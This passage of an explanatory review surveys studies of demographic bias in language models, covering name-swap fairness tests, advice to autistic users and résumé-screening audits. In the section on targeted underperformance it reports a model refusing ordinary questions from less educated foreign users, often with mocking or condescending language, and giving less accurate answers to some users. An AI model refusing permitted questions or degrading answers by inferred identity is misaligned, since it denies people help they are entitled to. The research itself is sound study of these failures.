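In this example the net rate is zero. If women got education projects 50% of the time and men 10%, the two shares would be 45% (0.5 × 0.9) and 5% (0.5 × 0.1), for a net rate of 40%. In reality, the mix of projects differed between users called Ashley and Anthony, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

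To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal details from the chats and had GPT-4o produce only overall statistics. The examples in the paper and those shown to human raters came from two public collections of chats.

For every model, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of requests. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, and highest for writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on that task, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name. GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, including their accuracy and clarity, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

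The study also adds to the evidence that post-training reduces some kinds of bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four finished models with earlier versions trained to follow instructions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in the earlier versions.

### How far to trust the developer's figures

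OpenAI tested its own products with its own model, GPT-4o, as the judge, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the chats are private. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.86 on gender, and the best models from Meta and Anthropic did about as well. GPT-4o's ratings were less reliable on race, with correlations of 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates for race are therefore less certain than those for gender.

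The result also depends on how the chatbot receives the name. With Custom Instructions, OpenAI's software included an instruction that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which should discourage the model from using the name. Rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. A company that builds a chatbot on the same model with different instructions could get different results.

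The larger limitation, as in hiring tests that swap names, is that a name is only one clue to who a user is. Users also differ in how they write and what they ask about. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that other information probably matters. The study covered only English, two genders and names common in the United States.

OpenAI has since made the method a routine test, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives newer results. In this version, the user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" and then makes one of more than 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten. The scores were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, or about one biased answer in a hundred,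 with no clear trend.

Even after the division, these scores are about ten times the 2024 ceiling of 0.1%. The requests and the way of giving the name both changed, so the higher scores do not mean that newer models are worse. They do suggest that dividing by ten is too crude to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The test may also miss new problems, because a later model may show bias on different requests from those that exposed it in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6, still with GPT-4o as the judge.

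### Less accurate answers for some users

OpenAI found no difference in response quality between users with different names, but a name reveals little about a person's education or command of English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested those traits directly by placing a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science or common misconceptions. The right answer was the same for everyone, so any drop in accuracy meant worse service rather than a useful adaptation to the user.

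On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while the drop for GPT-4 was too small to be statistically significant. Accuracy was lowest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country mattered less for highly educated users, though Claude was less accurate for Iranians on both sets of questions.

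Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. In others, Claude declined because the question seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

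Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways that training could cause this. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match what they already believe, which would teach a model to repeat misconceptions to people who seem uninformed. Training a model not to mislead anyone may also teach it to withhold an answer from a user who seems unlikely to understand it.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Another model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may be caricatures. People rarely give a biography before asking a science question, though a chatbot with a memory could build up a similar profile over time. The three models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe an early generation of assistants. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite other work from 2024 which found that a model gave longer and more detailed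 answers to users it inferred were men than to those it inferred were women.

### What newer models do with a guess

A small, informal experiment in 2026 examined whether models act on what they infer about users. It first tested three small open models. Changing their internal activity to represent a user of higher social class raised the salaries they recommended by 141%.

Outsiders cannot alter the internal activity of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, so the experimenter then tested these models by changing the conversation. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, a difference of about 2%. But it later estimated that the first user earned $800,000 to $1 million a year and the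 second about $85,000, a roughly tenfold difference. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

Users' names had little effect on the practical advice the models gave. When users called José and Wei asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both, although in fiction they gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with names such as Emily, Jamal and Maria asked about chest symptoms, all 40 replies recommended getting medical attention.

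Recommendations for leisure varied more. Users who included a cheerful greeting and a smiley face when asking for a book were more likely to get romance, while those who asked bluntly were more likely to get science fiction or thrillers. The models' later responses described the cheerful user as probably a woman. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife for those who seemed masculine.

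The experimenter guesses that post-training has left the stereotypes in place but taught models not to use them where doing so would look like discrimination. The results fit that idea, but they come from few conversations, and 40 similar medical replies cannot rule out a rare but serious difference. The books suggested may also reflect the tone of the request, since a man who writes cheerfully might want a light read too. Repeating the test with only the name changed would separate the effect of gender from that of tone.

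### Advice after a user discloses autism

Some autistic people tell a chatbot about their autism because they want advice that suits them. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes the advice. They took 12 stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance, and had six models write 120 dilemmas for each. A typical dilemma is whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day or go home to rest. The models then chose between the two options, giving 345,000 answers.

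Disclosing autism most changed the models' advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise. On average, disclosure made the six models about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining. Most of the models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. Disclosure had little effect in dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or meanness, so the models did not apply every stereotype they might have learned.

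The researchers also asked for the same advice on behalf of users who said they had a stereotypical trait or its opposite, such as introversion or extroversion. If the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted", mentioning either one should change the advice most in the same dilemmas. This was partly true for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a correlation of 0.55 on invitations. But averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 across models. Something else must explain much of the change, perhaps a general tendency to be cautious with anyone who mentions a disability.

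Wohn and colleagues then showed some of the results to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, and one thought an assumption behind it was blunt but not necessarily wrong. Others found the advice infantilising and worried that it would keep people from meeting their social needs. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

### Telling help from stereotyping

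These disagreements are hard to settle by requiring identical treatment, because some users make the disclosure to get different advice, and a chatbot that ignored it would fail them. OpenAI likewise says it wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences, but without harmful stereotypes. For factual questions, it is fairly clear which differences are acceptable. Simpler wording may help someone still learning English, but a wrong answer or a refusal does not. A test can therefore score accuracy separately from style and require equal accuracy for everyone.

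Advice has no single correct answer, but a test can check whether a model gives more weight to a label than to what users say about themselves. Researchers could ask a model whether to accept an invitation, using four versions of the same question: one with no personal details, one that mentions autism, one that mentions a love of parties, and one that mentions both. A model that uses autism only to fill in what it doesn't know about the user should give much the same advice in the last two versions, unless the situation involves something else that autism affects, such as a very noisy venue. If it still tells the autistic user who loves parties to stay at home, it is putting the stereotype ahead of what the user said. Wohn and colleagues tested traits and autism separately, so their method would need only the combined version added.

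When a user mentions autism and nothing else, advice based on the average autistic person fails everyone who differs from that average, just as advice based on the average for a user's country does. A chatbot could avoid many of these mistakes by first asking whether the evening sounds fun or exhausting. Researchers could compare the two approaches by having autistic people bring their own dilemmas, rate the advice without knowing which approach produced it, and rate it again some weeks later. The later ratings matter because advice to avoid something stressful may feel kind at first but leave a person lonelier.

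Adapting to an inferred identity is harder to defend, because users cannot correct an assumption they do not know about. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and control whether it affects the answer. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies offering a chatbot disclose how they personalise it and test its fairness at several levels. To find out how its chatbot adapts to users, a company would have to vary the clues about the user's identity in a conversation and measure how the answers change, because the models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment rarely revealed their guesses when asked.

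## Which applicants the models favour in résumé screening

Job applicants rarely see what a model wrote about them, so they have even less chance than chatbot users to correct a wrong assumption. Researchers disagree about which applicants models favour. In a 2024 experiment, models that rank résumés strongly preferred white names and often preferred men's names over women's. In a larger 2026 experiment, every tested chat model released since 2024 either treated Black and white names about equally or slightly favoured Black names. Several other experiments suggest that chat models prefer women. The evidence on race is more mixed, and in some tests Black men do worst while Black women do best.

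### Ranking résumés by similarity

The main evidence of a disadvantage for Black and female applicants comes from tests of embedding models, which turn a document into a long list of numbers rather than generating text. Documents with similar content get similar lists, so a search engine can compare these lists to find the pages that best match a query. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested such models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using a job description as the query and ranking résumés by how well they matched it.

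They first scaled each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. The similarity between a résumé *r* and a job description *d* is then:

similarity = *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*d*ₙ

Suppose a model encodes each document as a list of two numbers, instead of the thousands used in practice. If the job description is (0.6, 0.8) and the résumé is (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The model encodes the name along with the rest of the résumé, so changing only the name might shift the résumé to (0.82, 0.57) and lower the similarity to about 0.95. If the cut-off for an interview falls between these two scores, the name decides whether the applicant gets one, even though neither score measures whether the applicant can do the job.

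Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executive, accountant and schoolteacher. They made versions of each résumé with 80 first names and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description, then tested whether some groups were overrepresented. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each of three models in each of the nine occupations.

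| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

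These are percentages of tests, and each test counts the same whether the gap was barely significant or very large. The figure of 85.1% therefore does not mean that white applicants took 85% of the places.

The result for race also depends heavily on which names the researchers chose. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of web text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan instead used white names as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original preference may therefore have been for familiar names. Such a preference would still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer in the text a model learned from, but it would make the original result weaker evidence that the models responded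 to race itself.

Models may also split rare names into pieces. In a later audit of search models, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 16 of the 18 Black names were split, compared with 8 of the 18 white names. A test with such names cannot fully separate the effect of race from the effect of splitting.

All three of Wilson and Caliskan's models were adaptations of Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, so the 27 tests are weak evidence about embedding models in general. The three models still differed, as only one ever favoured Black names and a different one was the only one to favour women's. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, argue that open models can give an idea of how commercial hiring tools behave, since vendors seldom let outsiders test them. That is reasonable for a tool that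 uses similar embeddings to shorten a long list of applicants, but the results are much weaker evidence about a chat model that reads an application and decides whether to advance it.

### The reversal in chat models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 chat models from eight developers on decisions of that kind. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one typically white and the other typically Black. The model received one candidate at a time, with the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs, using 13 of the models.

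In the table, a positive race gap means the model advanced more white-named candidates, and a positive gender gap means it advanced more men. Parentheses mark gaps that chance could explain after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Year | Share advanced in the race test | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
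| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | (−0.40) | not tested |
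| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5 advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black ones. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, favouring the Black name in 2,183 pairs and the white one in 1,460. On gender, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured men, and nine of the other twelve clearly favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

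### Why race and gender need separate combinations

An average race gap can hide large differences between men and women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs, with education, experience and skills drawn at random from real distributions. The table shows how each group's average score and chance of reaching 80 points differed from those of white men with similar records.

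| Group | Difference in score | Difference in the share scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Compared with white men, Black applicants averaged (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 = 0.038 points higher and white applicants averaged (0.223 + 0) / 2 = 0.112 points higher. The overall race gap was therefore about 0.07 points in favour of white applicants, which was not significant at the usual level. An employer who checked race alone could conclude that Black and white applicants did about equally well, although the model gave Black men the lowest scores and Black women the highest.

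GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that about 6% of Black men's résumés scored five points lower and the rest stayed the same. For an applicant at 80, losing five points can decide whether the application goes any further.

The pattern extended beyond GPT-3.5. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes the researchers' expanded version of the study, which tested GPT-3.5 and four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. Black men also fared worst with Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, though the method was very different.

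This complicates the reversal that Gao and colleagues report. Their race test compared candidates of the same gender, but they published only one race gap per model, averaged over men and women. A gap near zero could mean that a model treats every group alike, or that it favours Black women and marks down Black men by similar amounts. Their data include all four combinations of race and gender, so publishing separate race gaps for men and women would show which explanation is right for these models.

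### How far the change is generational

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a shift across generations of models, from favouring white men to favouring minorities and women, and then toward neutrality. Their evidence that the earliest generation favoured white men comes entirely from GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model they tested, and other researchers have obtained different results from it. An and colleagues found that it favoured women over men of both races. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and, on average, all three minority groups they tested.

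In Gaebler and colleagues' test on the Texas teaching applications, most of the eight models, including some from 2023 such as Claude 2, rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The race gaps were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. The researchers also varied the prompt for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions four times, left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The gaps kept the same direction after every change.

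The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and again found a slight preference for women and minorities. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, summarised the same research, so the "Wharton study" is not additional evidence. Wharton helped to fund the research, and one of its professors co-wrote the paper.

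OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, and Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so changes in the model may explain some of the disagreement. They cannot explain all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that studies like these differ in their models, applications, signals of identity and measures all at once. Differences between old and new results from separate studies are therefore poor evidence that models have changed. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model the same test, but they would need several more models from 2023 to show that GPT-3.5 was typical of its time.

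The later return to neutrality appears mainly in OpenAI's models, whose race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to −0.14. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The gap widened for Anthropic's models, from −0.35 for Claude 3 Haiku to −0.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the Claude 3 Haiku gap could be due to chance. It narrowed for Meta's, but its two models also differ greatly in size, so the improvement might have nothing to do with the four months between their releases.

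Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that one feature of training could explain both. The correlation between the race and gender gaps, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.31 across the 13 models tested for both. Without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07, so the later models show no such link. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has by far the largest preference for women but no clear race gap.

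The test conditions further limit the conclusion. All the jobs were entry-level, the prompts didn't describe the work, and the models had to answer in one word. The researchers also switched off reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, although an employer might well leave it on. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in one test and 45% in the other, an unexplained difference given that the profiles were similar.

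Names are also the cue developers are most likely to have noticed. The models in Törnberg's experiment slightly favoured Black names but penalised dialect. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 model versions and found that newer ones matched candidates to jobs better but still showed bias related to educational background, which a test cannot detect if it gives both candidates the same degree.

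On the same simple test, none of 13 chat models released between 2024 and early 2026 reproduced the preference for white names that field experiments have found in human employers. It is uncertain whether most earlier chat models showed that preference, so the claim of a reversal across generations is not well supported.

### The preference for women

Other experiments support the result for gender, with some exceptions. Rozado's hiring study gave 22 models two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate suited the job better. It then swapped the names and asked again, so each CV appeared once under each gender. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. The preference for women was statistically significant in all 22 models and in every profession except carpentry. Adding a line that stated each candidate's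 gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

The preference vanished when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men and women equally often, which confirms that the names had caused it, not some difference between the CVs. Larger models and reasoning models were no less biased than the others. Gender mattered less than position on the page, since the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time.

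Models had also written the CVs and job descriptions, so the two candidates were very closely matched. The test is therefore sensitive to even a slight preference, but the 56.9% figure does not measure how often a woman would beat a better-qualified man. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Gao and colleagues did find gender gaps when models judged one candidate at a time, but they used far more candidates per model, so they could detect much smaller effects.

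*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), an early report of the same tendency, found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was strongest in healthcare. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. Those models included LLaMA 13B, from 2023, so this study also gives some reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's preference for men was typical of its generation.

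The preference for women also appears outside the American setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on applications with Japanese names and found that four scored women significantly higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, women's average advantage was about a third of the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, almost as large as for the much older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured women in this test, although it had shown no gender gap in the test by Gao and colleagues.

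In most of the experiments, chat models favour women, whether they score applicants, compare them or answer yes or no. The clearest exception is *FAIRE* (2025), in which models ranked candidates, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o-mini gave women an average rank of 1.25 and men 1.75, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men 1.11 and women 1.89. Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked men higher, by a smaller margin. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women in the studies by Rozado and by An and colleagues, so no single result here shows that the model has a fixed preference.

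### How large the gaps are

Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people apply for jobs, 5,000 from each of two groups. The table shows how many more applicants from the favoured group than from the other would advance if the gap matched the one in each experiment. The first two rows use the field experiments on human employers by Kline and colleagues and by Bertrand and Mullainathan, and the others use the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured. The last column shows how much higher the favoured group's rate is relative to the other's.

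| Who screens | Favoured group | Gap, in points | Extra applicants who advance | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US employers, published 2022 | White | 2.1 | 105 | 9% |
| Boston and Chicago employers, 2001–2002 | White | 3.2 | 160 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 2.12 | 106 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black | 3.01 | 150 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Black | 1.60 | 80 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear preference | 0.14 | 7 | 0.2% |
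| Claude 3 Haiku | Women | 5.80 | 290 | 26% |

The largest race gaps in the models are about the same size, in percentage points, as those among human employers. They are smaller in relative terms because the models advance a much larger share of applicants. GPT-3.5 advanced 91%, so its preference for white names is easier to see in the rejections. It rejected roughly 8% of white-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones, making Black-named candidates about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is large by any of these measures, whereas Kline and colleagues found no average gender gap among human employers.

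The gaps could be different for an employer who interviews only a few of the applicants. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when only applicants with the highest score passed. The gaps that An and colleagues found would also be modest at a single employer. With 10,000 applicants, 2,500 from each combination of race and gender, a cut-off of 80 points would advance 35 fewer Black men than white men. VoxDev estimates that about 150,000 Black men could be affected across the United States, but that would require employers throughout the country to rely on such scores and use a similar cut-off.

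The average gap also leaves out decisions that depend on the applicant's name but cancel out, some favouring the white candidate and others the Black one. GPT-5.4-mini, the most even-handed model in the table, gave different answers to the two candidates in 7.4% of the race pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so random variation should explain little of this. At that rate, swapping a white name for a Black one, or the reverse, would change the decision for about 740 of the 10,000 applicants, even though the totals for the two groups would differ by only seven.

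## Why hiring studies reach different results

GPT-3.5 favoured men in one large audit and women in another. Gao and colleagues asked it whether to offer matched candidates a phone interview, and it advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. When An and colleagues asked it to score résumés from 0 to 100, women averaged 0.452 points more than men. Neither result is plausibly due to chance. The two audits used different résumés, prompts and kinds of answer. Much of the disagreement among hiring studies comes from differences like these, and some comes from tests too noisy or too small to settle the question.

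### Interviews, scores and pay

Asking a model for a yes-or-no decision instead of a score could be enough to reverse a result. GPT-3.5 advanced about 91% of candidates in the race test by Gao and colleagues, so its yes-or-no answers mainly show which candidates it places in the bottom tenth, while an average score reflects all of them. Suppose every man scored 77, nine in ten women scored 80 and the tenth scored 60. Women would have the higher average, at 78, but a pass mark of 65 would reject only women. Neither paper tested this explanation, and updates to GPT-3.5 between the two tests may also have contributed to the difference.

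Keita and colleagues made such comparisons easier by asking the same models for three outputs about the same résumés: a salary estimate, a list of ten suitable jobs and a short recommendation. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one male and one female for each of six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the candidate's qualifications or career. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and as a senior expert with fairness training.

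In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists differed much less, with a managerial job listed first 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions. The recommendations described female versions in warmer terms and male versions in more assertive ones, but mostly by repeating words that the researchers had put in the résumés.

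That inserted wording also complicates the salary result, because a model could pay a "technical" professional more than an "understanding" one without considering gender at all. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and added two mixed versions of each. One combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the wording typical of women, and the other did the reverse. With four versions, the effects are:

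name effect = ½ [(MM − FM) + (MF − FF)]

wording effect = ½ [(MM − MF) + (FM − FF)]

In codes such as MM and FF, the first letter is the gender of the name, title and pronouns, and the second is the gender of the wording. The two effects add up to MM − FF, the gap between the original male and female versions. The table shows the results for the recruiter role, as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions. Effects in parentheses could be due to chance.

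| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

Masculine wording raised the pay estimate for every model in both roles. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but only for Llama in the senior role. A study would therefore have found a clear pay gap in GPT-4o-mini if it changed the name, title, pronouns and wording together, but not if it changed only names. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 before this experiment, so it is unclear how much of that model's preference for male versions came from the wording.

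Models can also favor women in hiring and still offer them less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, published in 2026 but based on a 2024 master's thesis, used 120 real résumés and asked seven models three separate questions: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. The models generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. Across all industries, the gap was under three cents on the dollar, close to the range that Keita and colleagues found. The largest gap in a single industry was 11 cents, for Mistral in consulting, with a prompt instructing it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion.

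The models answered each question without seeing the others, so the lower offers were not a response to the higher hiring rate. The paper suggests that models may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias. A hiring decision may resemble the cases of discrimination that post-training covers, while a salary figure may repeat pay differences in the training text. Nobody has tested this, and the models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are old. But an employer who uses one model to choose candidates and set their pay cannot assume that testing its hiring decisions also covers its salary offers.

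### What remains after the name is removed

An audit can only detect bias that depends on the cues it includes. One résumé study found no racial or gender bias in GPT-3.5 but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested cues that remain on a résumé after an employer removes the name. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore that didn't require a particular language. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. A Malay candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build computers as a hobby. They made five variations of each résumé for each of the eight combinations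 of gender and ethnicity, which added 4,000 résumés to the original 100.

The models Tan and colleagues tested could identify ethnicity and gender from these details, scoring above 0.9 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. They then removed the details one type at a time to see which ones Gemini 3 Flash relied on. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, but did not help with gender. Adding activities raised the score for gender from 0.47 to 0.77, volunteering raised it to 0.86, and hobbies to 0.98. When 32 human participants saw all the details, they were about as accurate as the models.

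To test whether the details affected decisions, the researchers gave 18 models two tasks. In the first, a model chose between a résumé with the added details and the same résumé without them. In the second, it scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group received the highest score for a job. Résumés typical of Chinese men did best in both tasks. Those typical of Indian candidates did worst in the first task, and those typical of Malay women did worst in the second. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points.

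The gender result depended on the task, even with the same models and résumés. When models scored résumés separately, the male versions ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, the male versions ranked higher for Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower for Indian and Malay ones.

Most chat models favour women when a name is the cue, so the higher scores for men here may mean that training has corrected the response to names but not to hobbies. But an employer might also reasonably value some of the activities themselves, such as membership of a robotics club. Tan and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and the résumé listing Chinese still won most often. But Mandarin could help with customers in a country where about three quarters of residents are ethnically Chinese, whether or not the advertisement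 asks for it. The details were also deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés may reveal less.

Deleting names is therefore only a partial safeguard for employers. Removing hobbies and unrelated activities would take away much of the information about gender, and removing languages would take away most of the information about ethnicity, but languages and volunteer work are real qualifications for some jobs. The applicant's writing style would also remain. Human employers have the same problem with anonymous applications. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that they infer gender from other signals, and that women applying for male-dominated jobs are less likely to succeed if their cover letters sound less feminine.

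An employer could check an anonymised system by first testing whether a model can predict each applicant's group from the anonymised résumé. If the predictions are no better than chance, the system has little basis for treating the groups differently. If they are better than chance, the employer could swap the remaining clues between otherwise identical résumés and see whether the decisions change, since a model may be able to predict an applicant's group without that affecting its decisions.

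### Changes that have nothing to do with identity

When changing the name on a résumé changes a model's decision, the cause may be discrimination, or it may be a sensitivity to small edits in general, such as typing errors. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested this with four embedding models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job advertisement. They measured how often a small edit moved a résumé out of the top places.

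Changing the name to one typical of another race or gender pushed a résumé out of the top five nearly half the time. Replacing it with another name from the same group had a very similar effect, as did some edits that did not involve names. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's embedding model drop 73% of the résumés in its top five. Most of the movement after a change of race or gender therefore cannot be attributed to race or gender.

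A model can still be both unstable and biased. Mistral's model dropped 63% of its top five résumés when men's names became women's, but only 28% when women's names became men's. If the model were only unstable, the two figures should be about equal. The other three models dropped more résumés when women's names became men's. White men were most often the largest group among the top résumés for Mistral's model, while white women were most often the largest group for a Cohere model. Two researchers could use the same résumés and method and reach opposite conclusions about gender because they chose different models.

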